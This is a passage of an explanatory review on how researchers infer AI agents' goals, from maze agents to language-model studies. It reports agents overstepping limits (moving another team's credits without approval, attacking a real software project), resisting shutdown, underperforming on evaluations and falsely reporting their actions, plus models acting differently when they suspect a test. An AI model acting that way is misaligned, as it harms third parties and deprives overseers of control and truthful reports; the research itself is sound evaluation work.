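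The researchers then used two programs that stored levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on them repeatedly. The more advanced program also edited stored levels to create similar ones. In Cheese in the Corner, both programs prevented goal misgeneralization when only 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing. When given the exact best return, the more advanced program was robust in all three games at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000. If its edits could also turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones, it could work even when none of the underlying levels were distinguishing.

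Extending ordinary training was not an adequate substitute for the regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training were less effective at low shares than 200 million steps with most of those methods.

In Keys and Chests, the more advanced program lost its advantage and did worse than ordinary training when it estimated the best return from the agent's own runs. In levels with only three chests, an agent rarely achieves a high return by chance, so the estimated regret is too low in the levels most needed for training.

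### Mapping success across variants

To evaluate their finished agents, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 versions of one maze in Cheese in the Corner. Each version had the same walls and starting point for the mouse, but the cheese was in a different square. They ran an agent in each version and coloured the cheese's square to show the agent's average return.

These maps show where an agent fails as well as how often. Agents generally succeeded in more of the maze when training included more distinguishing levels or used a more advanced method, but some still failed at isolated positions. If an agent failed at six positions and succeeded at the other 116, its average success rate would still be 95%.

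The colours show return, not regret, so a square the mouse cannot reach looks like a blind spot. A tester can use the shortest path to tell the two apart.

The amount of evidence also varies across the map. Each agent ran for 512 steps per position, and an unsuccessful run lasts 128 steps. An agent that always fails therefore completes only four runs, while one that reaches the cheese in ten steps completes about 50. The positions that look worst have the least data, so a fixed number of runs per position would be better.

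### Why the worst result is usually too low

Even with equal numbers of runs, the worst result tends to exaggerate the failure. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 90% in each of 50 variants, and a tester runs it 20 times in each. In any one variant, it has a 4.3% chance of succeeding 15 times or fewer. The chance that this happens in at least one variant is

1 − (1 − 0.043)⁵⁰ ≈ 89%

The tester will therefore probably report a worst case of 75% or lower for an agent that has no weak variant. Adding variants tends to lower the score further, and with 500 variants the lowest result will almost certainly be 70% or less. Worst-case scores are comparable between agents only if the tester used the same number of variants and runs for each.

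*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) describes a related problem in comparing groups of people. Common measures of the performance gap between groups are too high, even when the model performs equally well for every group. Bootstrapping, which recalculates a result from resampled data, does not solve this because it measures the uncertainty around a biased estimate.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured this effect in language models by putting long strings of made-up words before exam questions and recording how accuracy changed on each one. For GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model since superseded, average accuracy on one set of 500 questions rose by 0.3 percentage points, but accuracy on the tenth of questions with the largest declines fell by an average of 20.6 points.

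To see how much of that decline was chance, they repeated the calculation with resampled answers to the original questions, which had no made-up words. The worst tenth still appeared to decline by 10.6 points. They also used half of the answers to choose the worst questions and the other half to measure the decline, which came to 12.0 points. The made-up words therefore had a real effect that didn't show in the average, but it was much smaller than the simple worst-case figure suggested.

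The easiest remedy is to choose the worst variants from one set of runs and measure them on new runs. Rutherford and colleagues did this with 10,000 solvable levels. They ran the agent ten times in each level, selected a fixed percentage with the lowest success rates, and reported the agent's average result on new runs in those levels.

Retesting removes the bias for the selected variants, but the first round may miss the truly worst variant. For example, it could miss a variant with a true success rate of 75% when the other 49 have a rate of 90%.

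| Retest every variant with | Chance of including the weak variant | Average number of retests |
|---|---|---|
| 16 or fewer successes out of 20 | 77% | About 7 |
| 17 or fewer successes out of 20 | 91% | About 17 |

The higher limit misses the weak variant less often but requires more runs. If the tester cannot run the agent again, the worst result needs a stricter test. When all 50 variants have a true success rate of 90%, the chance that the agent succeeds in 12 or fewer of 20 runs on any of them is only about 2%. A result that low would be good evidence of a real weakness, while 15 out of 20 would not.

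When a tester can run each variant only a few times, they can also combine information from similar variants. *SureMap* (2024) notes that using the overall average as the estimate for every group is generally biased but can work well with little data because that estimate varies much less. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses a statistical model to estimate performance in groups with fewer than 25 observations. For a maze, such a model might predict success from the cheese's distance and direction. This could hide failures that occur only when the cheese is on one or two particular squares, so the tester should still retest variants with unusually low results individually.

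### What the worst variant reveals about the goal

Calculating regret requires an intended goal. High regret shows that the agent did badly on that goal, but not whether it was pursuing a different goal. If a mouse doesn't reach the cheese in the bottom-right of a maze, it may have gone to the top-left corner, or it may have got stuck.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also scored their agents on the proxy goal. In the distinguishing levels of Cheese in the Corner, agents that earned little for reaching the cheese earned a lot for reaching the corner, so they were not simply incapable. In Keys and Chests, the researchers counted the keys the mouse was holding. Distinguishing levels had only three chests, so a mouse with more than three keys had probably put too much weight on collecting them.

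A tester can do the same with any list of candidate goals by calculating the agent's regret on each. If an agent can reach the corner but often doesn't, "go to the corner" is a poor explanation of its behaviour.

The variant with the highest regret on the intended goal may not distinguish between the other candidates. When the cheese is in the bottom-right, a mouse that seeks the top-left corner and one that moves up and left whenever it can may take the same path. To tell them apart, the tester can build a maze in which the only route to the top-left corner first leads down and to the right.

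## What a single prompt can show about a language model's goals

A tester can describe two outcomes to a language model and ask which it prefers, "A" or "B". This is similar to a cue-conflict test on an image, because the tester writes the whole input and the model picks one of the options. The tester can also easily make minimal edits, such as changing only an amount of money. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, a choice between money and a car. It chose $10,000 over the car, but chose the car over $1,000.

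### Turning choices into a ranking

Mazeika and colleagues collected descriptions of 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, their program started with a random selection and then focused on pairs whose ranking was still uncertain.

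To turn the choices into a ranking, they assumed that the utility of an outcome, meaning how much the model values it, varies from one question to the next around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the average for x is 1 higher than for y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The researchers looked for the averages and variances that best fitted the observed choices.

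A model that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has no consistent ranking of the three. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. The fitted utilities should also predict choices that weren't used to fit them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which used seven newer models, the utilities predicted 94.4% of these choices on average.

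Consistency alone is weak evidence of a goal, because any fixed score produces a ranking without cycles. A model that had only learned how favourably people write about each outcome would pass both checks. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. The ranking therefore carried over to another kind of question, but the models were still only answering questions, not acting.

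### Order, wording and neutral answers

Asked to choose between a car and $3,000, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, and averaging the two orders made the fitted utilities more accurate. The interpretation is plausible here because GPT-4o made a clear choice when the sum was larger or smaller. The rankings also changed little when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors or relabelled the options.

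Changing the permitted answers had a much larger effect. *Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale, which forced a preference, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

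Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they did not directly test the ten-to-one figure. Their result has two plausible explanations. The forced choice may have turned a trivial leaning into an apparent preference, or the model may have learned to answer sensitive questions neutrally while still favouring some countries elsewhere. A tester could test the second explanation by giving the model a task that requires it to allocate aid without asking what it prefers, such as ranking requests for aid.

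The dispute resembles the one over shape bias, where restricting the list of labels changed the score for the same networks and images. Other details of a test can change its result too. When Khan and colleagues asked five models to rate cover letters written to express different cultural traits, requiring reasons before the rating significantly changed the results for three of the six traits.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how much the answers a model is allowed to give affect the match between its general statements and its specific choices. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for 24 models, first by asking which value matters more, then by presenting dilemmas. For one Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when the model had to choose every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal"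 or "depends" to the general questions, which removed weak preferences from the first ranking. When the dilemmas allowed these answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few decisive choices remained. A tester should therefore run the test both with and without a neutral option, and report how often the model declines to choose.

### Making the model carry out its choice

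Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show through choices with consequences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing their general principles with their choices in detailed scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a choice about an imaginary runaway trolley is still hypothetical. The same objection applies to the dilemmas in *Mind the Gap*.

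Wang and colleagues asked 20 models to choose one of two tasks and then do it. When one version of a task was twice as long as the other, models generally chose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the asker. The fitted effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one at the reference level only about 14% of the time.

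This is better evidence than a hypothetical choice, but the model still makes its choice in the first line of its answer, so the test doesn't show whether it would take extra steps to reach a task it prefers. The test also doesn't separate means from ends. For example, a model might choose a short sorting task because it is less likely to make mistakes on it.

Preferences measured in single questions can also differ from those in longer interactions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight models gave to a partner's payoff and to environmental outcomes, and found that both weights were higher in one-off questions than in strategic games. But some preferences do affect longer tasks. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models' persistence in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money.

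### Statements, beliefs and actions

A model may give the right answer about its situation and then act as if it had given the wrong one. Okcu and colleagues studied this in October 2026 with 200 runs of gpt-oss-20b, comprising 3,194 decisions, in the text maze with a key and a locked door. They used probes on the network's activations to estimate where it took itself to be, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They combined these estimated beliefs with the values they had inferred from its moves, and defined

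belief–action gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken

where both expectations use the decoded beliefs. Suppose the beliefs give a 70% chance that the agent is in square 1 and a 30% chance that it is in square 2. Going up is worth 2 points from square 1 and nothing from square 2, while going left is worth 1 point from either. Going up has an expected value of 1.4, so an agent that goes left has a gap of 0.4. If it knew its square, it could expect 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 points. The remaining 0.3 is a loss from uncertainty, which says nothing about whether the agent acted on its beliefs.

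The average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, while the loss from uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314. The model's moves therefore fitted its decoded beliefs better after reasoning, although those beliefs had become less precise. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers fitted separate values for the two conditions, and even the better set predicted fewer than half of the held-out moves. Some of the drop in the gap may come from the fitting.

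Okcu and colleagues also questioned the model directly. In three cases it correctly answered that a neighbouring square was a wall but still tried to walk into it. They picked these cases from the failures to illustrate the problem, so the cases don't show how common it is. They also asked the questions in separate prompts, so the model may have worked out the answer only when asked.

In an ordinary chat, a tester cannot make even this comparison, because the model's only action is writing the reply. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that it is especially hard to attribute beliefs and intentions to language models in simple conversations, and that the evidence may not determine them at all. Suppose a prompt casts the model as a car dealer with a faulty car, and the model tells a customer that the car is sound. The model may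 be trying to deceive the customer, it may be playing a part in what it believes is fiction, or the prompt may have changed what it believes about the car. The tester's conclusion about the model's goal depends on which belief the tester assumes it has.

As a remedy, they suggest comparing closely related situations. For example, a dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may intend to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, the learned habit is the better explanation. Similarly, a tester could vary what the customer already knows about the car and see whether the model changes what it says.

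### When the prompt states the goal

Language-model agents usually receive a goal in their prompt, so "do as told" is always a candidate goal. To test it, a tester can keep the task the same and swap the stated goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, did this with a simulated investment fund. They told agents either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, then sent them news and emails that favoured the other goal without ordering them to change. They measured

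goal drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − share under pressure

and counted negative values as zero. If an agent invests 80% of its budget in suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it, its drift is 0.2.

The experiments used four models, all since superseded, with 20 random seeds. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. An agent that only followed its prompt would have scored zero in both cases. The difference could mean that the models favoured low emissions, or that the messages against profit were more persuasive. Adding that the stated goal was the agent's "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

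"Do as told" is also ambiguous when two people give instructions. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put the profit goal in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, and the emissions goal in a user's message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. Both groups did what someone had told them, though Menon and colleagues suggest that some models may have followed the latest instruction because they suspected a test.

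### Whether the goal survives a long task

In a long task, a model's earlier outputs become part of its input, so the tester no longer controls everything the model reads. Even one sentence can change what the model does. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the maze agent's reasoning and added a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct. The agent always switched to that move when the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 70%, and it switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

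Arike and colleagues tested the effect of a longer history by telling agents to pursue profit temporarily and then return to minimising emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought unsuitable stocks after the switch back, even when the profit phase had lasted 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy unsuitable ones.

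To find the cause, the researchers replaced the first phase with a single meaningless message of the same length, and drift was much lower in nearly all cases. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents were copying the pattern of their earlier replies, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

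Menon and colleagues repeated the investment task with newer models, which have since been superseded. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then asked them to continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal.

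A model can also be misled by its own history. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers edited the system prompt to state the emissions goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch goals, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. The models that failed may have overlooked the edit or given more weight to their earlier actions. A one-turn test of the new prompt could not reveal this problem because it would leave out the 15 steps that caused it.

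The drift score in these newer tests measures what the agent holds, not what it has just bought. If 30% of a fully invested portfolio is in unsuitable stocks, drift is 0.3, even if every new purchase is suitable. After one long change of goals, several models bought the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. The prompt required them to use the whole budget, so keeping the old stocks was a failure to follow the goal, but a tester should still report purchases and holdings separately.

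These models often identified the correct goal but did not fully pursue it, so asking them about their goal would have given a reassuring answer. In the 2025 tests, by contrast, models that drifted more also stated the wrong goal more often. A stated goal can be useful evidence, but the tester has to check it against behaviour in the same task.

Drift also depends on the task. Most of the newer models recovered from inherited drift when Menon and colleagues asked them to order a hospital queue instead of managing a fund. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that drift in programming tasks depended on the direction of the conflict, and identified the model's values, outside pressure and accumulated context as likely factors.

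### Choosing between a question and a run

A one-turn test can support claims about what a model chooses or can work out when given a particular prompt. To support claims about what it will pursue, researchers need a run in which the model acts, sees the results and continues from its own history. Small departures can also compound over such a run.

| Claim | Test needed |
|---|---|
| The model chooses X over Y | One-turn questions in both orders, with and without a neutral answer |
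| Its choices form a stable ranking | Many such questions, in several wordings and formats |
| It can recognise a relevant fact | A one-turn question about that fact |
| It uses the fact when it acts | Runs in which the tester changes the fact |
| It will give something up to get X | Runs in which reaching X costs extra steps or reward |
| It pursues X whatever the prompt says | Runs with the stated goal swapped |
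| It keeps to a goal for 100 steps | Runs of at least 100 steps, with its own earlier outputs |

One-turn tests are still a good way to find candidate goals. For example, if a model consistently chooses low emissions over high profits, the tester has reason to build an investment task in which the two conflict.

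## Testing language-model agents with matched task variants

Running a language model through a whole task shows what it does, but often not why. An agent that breaks a rule to finish its work may care more about finishing than about the rule. It may also have misunderstood the rule, or suspect that the task is only a test. A tester can separate these explanations by building matched variants, versions of a task that differ in one factor, and comparing how often the agent breaks the rule in each.

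### One shortcut under eight conditions

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko tested language-model agents on seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud budget is running out and the agent has to keep the team's services from slowing down. The official procedure is to adjust the services, request an extension and record the decision. The shortcut is to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the agent can use someone else's account or interfere with the controls that will shut down its machine.

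The prompt never mentions the shortcut, so the agent has to discover it by reading files and trying tools. At the end, a program inspects the files and services and records whether the agent finished the task and, separately, whether it took the shortcut. The program doesn't rely on the agent's own account, which was sometimes false. For example, Gemini 3 Flash moved credits without approval and then reported a "finance-approved credit transfer".

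Ten models, most of them since superseded, attempted every variant of every task three times. This gave 1,680 runs, or 210 per variant.

| Variant | Runs with the shortcut | Compared with | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut useful but forbidden, official route open | 4 | | |
| Agent monitored | 6 | Baseline | +1.0 |
| Rule vague | 14 | Baseline | +4.8 |
| Stakes critical | 4 | Baseline | 0.0 |
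| Stakes critical and existential | 3 | Stakes critical | −0.5 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 | Baseline | +6.2 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | Shortcut permitted | −7.6 |
| Official route blocked | 37 | Baseline | +15.7 |

(The paper gives the counts for the first and last rows. The others follow from the published differences and the total.)

Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1% overall, and had permission in 18 of those runs. In the four variants with a clear prohibition and an open official route, agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2%. When the official route was blocked, they took the shortcut in 17.6% of runs.

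Shortcut rates also varied widely across models and tasks. Three of the seven tasks produced 84.9% of the shortcut cases. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 66.3% of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. The two Gemini models took it 14.8 percentage points more often than the other eight models. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues resampled whole tasks and models, which gave a 95% interval of 3.4 to 28.4 points for this gap. Treating every run as independent would have given a narrower interval of about 11 to 19 points.

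### What the contrasts show about motive

Agents took the shortcut in 17 runs when it helped with the task, but in only 1 when it did not. Both variants gave the same permission to use it, so the agents were probably using the shortcut to complete the task, not just trying every tool they found. The comparison works like giving a maze agent a key that opens nothing.

Blocking the official route shows what agents do when they must either break the rule or leave the task unfinished. In one such run of the budget task, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 were both still 500 credits short after trying the official steps. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped, while GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and said the finance department would reconcile the transfer later.

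In most runs with a blocked route, the agent did not take the shortcut. It may have been respecting the rule, or it may have failed to find the shortcut or work out how to use it. A ninth variant, with the official route blocked and the shortcut permitted, would test how often agents can find and use the shortcut. If they took it in 90% of those runs, inability could explain few of the cases where they did not take it when it was prohibited, but if they took it in only 20%, inability could explain most of them.

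Raising the stakes made no measurable difference, but each variant had only four cases. Even if all runs are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2.6 to +2.6 percentage points, so higher stakes could have doubled the baseline rate of 1.9% without the test detecting it. An effect as large as that of blocking the official route would have been obvious.

The records of the runs also suggest that most agents took the shortcut to finish the assigned task. With the help of language models, the researchers reviewed all 86 cases and confirmed a task-directed shortcut in 83. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 78 it linked the shortcut to the task in its messages. Two of the three unconfirmed cases were probably scoring errors, in which the program misclassified commands that read a file as attempts to change it.

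A follow-up with the two Gemini models tested whether they would still break the rule if they had an acceptable way to stop. On the three tasks with the most cases, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked, but in 4 of 18 when they could complete the task by reporting the obstacle. Agents that wanted the other team's credits for their own sake would have had little reason to change. But either reminding the agents to report obstacles or stating the task's rule in the prompt also reduced the count to 4, so part of the original behaviour may have come from giving the rule too little weight.

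Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues show through their contrasts that usefulness affects behaviour, but they do not claim to have identified the models' goals. An agent may try to finish a task because it was told to, because training rewarded finished tasks, or for some other reason. The researchers also found no direct evidence of strategic planning against users.

The results also do not establish instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources. Testing that idea would require varying the final goal and checking whether the agent still pursued the same means.

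### When instructions are ambiguous

Agents took the shortcut in 14 runs when the rule was vague, compared with 4 when it was clear. Ambiguity was also central to a dispute over whether language models resist being shut down.

In 2025 Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems and warned them that their machine might shut down before they finished. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on. One possible explanation was self-preservation. Another was that the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it was unclear which instruction took priority.

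In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) examined the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment. They concluded that the model resisted shutdown because it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting.

Clearer instructions worked better for some models than for others. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes increasingly firm wordings that Palisade had tried. The firmest wording was that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Firmer wording reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disobeyed.

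*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) extended the work to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message. This is hard to explain by ambiguity alone, because models are generally supposed to give the system prompt priority.

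Both groups, including Schlatter and colleagues, describe the models as resisting in order to complete the task, not to survive. It is still unclear how much of the resistance came from confusion. A firm instruction makes the priority clear, but it also gives the model a stronger reason to comply, so it could stop resistance from a confused model or from one that understood the original instruction but had a weak preference for finishing the task.

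A tester can try to separate these explanations by asking the model, in a copy of the run, which instruction takes priority. If it answers correctly and still disables the shutdown mechanism, confusion is a less likely explanation. To test for self-preservation, the tester can announce the shutdown after the model has submitted its last answer. A model that resisted only to finish the problems would have no reason to resist at that point.

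### Designing an environment that can reveal a motive

Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, drew five principles from building more than 20 test environments.

| Principle | An environment that breaks it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The cause should be uncertain | A tutor told to withhold an answer withholds it | See whether the model's reasoning points at once to a single explanation |
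| The behaviour should be surprising | A model writing to investors discloses that its company's product is used for mass surveillance | Ask whether a well-known tendency, such as honesty, predicts the behaviour |
| The user's intent should be clear | The shutdown test, before the wording changed | Clarify the priorities and see whether the behaviour disappears |
| The environment should not nudge the model | Notes from an "earlier instance" tell the model to leave a file out of its report, and why | Look for material that supplies both the bad action and a justification |
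| The situation should be realistic | The code of a guessing game reveals where the answer is stored | Ask whether this could happen in practice |

The first two principles are mainly for researchers who want to practice investigating difficult cases. A tester who only wants to know an agent's goal does not need surprise, but should still follow the other three principles.

Realism matters partly because a model in a fictional scenario may only be playing a role, as in the car-dealer example. Smith and colleagues note that researchers often use such scenarios because models otherwise rarely deceive.

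Kroiz and colleagues applied their principles to a test that seemed to show self-preservation. They told DeepSeek R1, an older open model, that they were evaluating it for deployment. In a documentation file, they added that a model scoring above 50% in arithmetic would not be deployed and would have abilities removed. R1 could score nearly 100%, but in about 60% of runs it scored 50% or less.

R1's reasoning suggested a different motive. R1 often quoted a sentence from the prompt about determining whether it could be deployed, and concluded that the user wanted it to score low. The researchers removed that sentence, lengthened the file, and marked the section on consequences as being for developers only. The rate of low scores fell to 6.5% of runs. In a second version, they moved the consequences to a list of past changes at the end of the file, with a note that the policy still applied,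 and the rate fell to 4.2%. This was close to the rate when R1 had an incentive to do well. For OpenAI's o3, the rate fell from 31.6% to zero.

Kroiz and colleagues concluded that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained the low scores. But the edits also made the consequences less prominent and, in the first version, told models to ignore them. A model with the goal of being deployed might have stopped underperforming because it no longer took the threat into account. The companion article *Why did my model do that* acknowledges the general problem of determining what such an edit changes. A cleaner variant would leave the consequences where they were and add one sentence saying that the user wants as many correct answers as possible.

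Realistic environments without nudges tend to produce few cases of the behaviours testers want to study. Kroiz and colleagues found that current models rarely showed these behaviours consistently without some contrivance. *Instrumental Choices*, which follows their principles, found only 4 cases in 210 baseline runs. At that rate, a tester would need about 2,600 runs to collect 50 cases.

### Replaying a recorded run

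A tester can also start from a past incident and change what the agent knows. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model since superseded, on a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. AISI reported no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

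Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated characters. If this false belief caused the attack, correcting it should have made the model stop. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in a simulation with no internet access. In long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary so that it can keep working. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack, added up to 16 clarifications and let the model continue. The clarifications stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the model was on the real internet. In separate copies, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

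The clarifications changed the model's answers but not its actions. With about four clarifications, it said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still attacked as often as before, and with all 16 clarifications it attacked in every run. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 runs.

A false belief about the maintainer is therefore not a sufficient explanation, at least if the model's answers reflect what it believed while acting. They may not, since in some runs Mythos 5 continued to reason that the maintainer was simulated even when the summary contradicted this. The edits may also have made the summary look unreliable, because the new statements could conflict with the plan of attack that remained in it. That could explain some of the three runs in which the model ignored the ban.

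Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. One was that dates in 2026 showed the environment was artificial, although Mythos 5 had gone into service in June 2026. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones, so lack of ability does not explain them well. The researchers consider this evidence of motivated reasoning, probably in favour of completing the task.

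If they are right, a tester cannot always treat false beliefs and goals as competing explanations, because a goal can lead an agent to form false beliefs that excuse pursuing it. One sign of this is errors that consistently favor the agent's plan, since honest mistakes about whether a person is real should sometimes go against it.

Other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would cause harm. Six of the seven models compared showed this gap between answers and actions when the researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person, but it was clear in only three when they asked just whether the maintainer was real.

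To see whether the incident was exceptional, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver an attack in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. The last two models may have held back for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 stopped, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack in a scenario with fewer obstacles, so its score is weaker evidence than Opus 5.5's that the model respects the limits of a task.

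### When the agent suspects a test

Unlike an image classifier, a language-model agent can work out that someone is testing it and change its behavior in response. This can bias a test in either direction. An agent that thinks its surroundings are simulated may act more recklessly because it expects no real harm, while one that thinks the tester is checking its conduct may behave better than usual.

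Newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5 in the 100 scenarios, but they also suspected much more often that the scenarios were tests of their conduct. Suppose a model attacks in 60% of runs when it doesn't suspect such a test and never when it does. If suspicion rises from 2% to 90% of runs, the attack rate falls from 59% to 6%, even though the model would behave no better outside a test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the newer models' lower attack rate came from suspecting tests more often.

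Researchers usually measure awareness of being tested by searching the agent's written reasoning and messages. In *Instrumental Choices*, a broad keyword search flagged 103 of the 1,680 runs, and a review confirmed awareness in 11. The agent did not take the shortcut in ten of these. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test."

This method misses awareness that the agent does not put into words, and some model providers also encrypt part of the reasoning. A tester can instead ask the agent afterwards what the task was for. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when asked, it identified the scenario as at least partly such a test in 45% of cases. How often it suspected a test during the task is uncertain, because the question may have prompted the suspicion. Asking the same question after ordinary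 work would provide a baseline. If the agent also called 30% of ordinary tasks tests, much of the 45% would reflect a habit of guessing "test".

An agent's statement that its surroundings are simulated is also weak evidence that it would behave differently in reality. Mythos 5 made such statements while attacking a real project. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a model showed this kind of awareness in 0.76% of the company's real internal traffic. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the agent says the test is a simulation. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is harder to interpret because it correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

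Matched variants remove some of this bias. If awareness of being tested lowers the rate of rule-breaking by the same amount in both variants, the difference between them is unaffected. But a blocked official route may look more like a trap than an open one, and some of the Gemini runs that mentioned a test had a blocked route. Awareness could therefore lower rule-breaking more in the blocked variant, which would make the 15.7-point increase an underestimate. For this reason, a tester should report awareness separately for each variant.

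## Deciding whether one goal is the right description

Even careful tests may leave a tester with two accounts of an agent's goal, such as "it seeks the cheese but makes many mistakes" and "it seeks the cheese when the cheese is near and the corner when the cheese is far". More runs may favour one account, or there may be no single answer to which goal the agent pursues.

Feature reliance raises this problem less often, because it is a property of the function that maps pictures to labels. Once a tester has chosen the photographs and a way of smoothing them, the share of accuracy the classifier keeps is a definite number. Reliance also comes in degrees. A network can depend heavily on texture and slightly on outline, so testers don't have to decide which is its real feature. A goal, however, is a summary of a whole policy, and testers use it to predict behaviour in levels the agent has not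 yet played. Two summaries can fit every run so far and still imply different behaviour in new levels, and the policy may not follow either of them closely.

### Goals as a way to predict behaviour

Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that attributing beliefs and desires is a strategy for prediction, which he calls the intentional stance. The observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. On his view, to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts.

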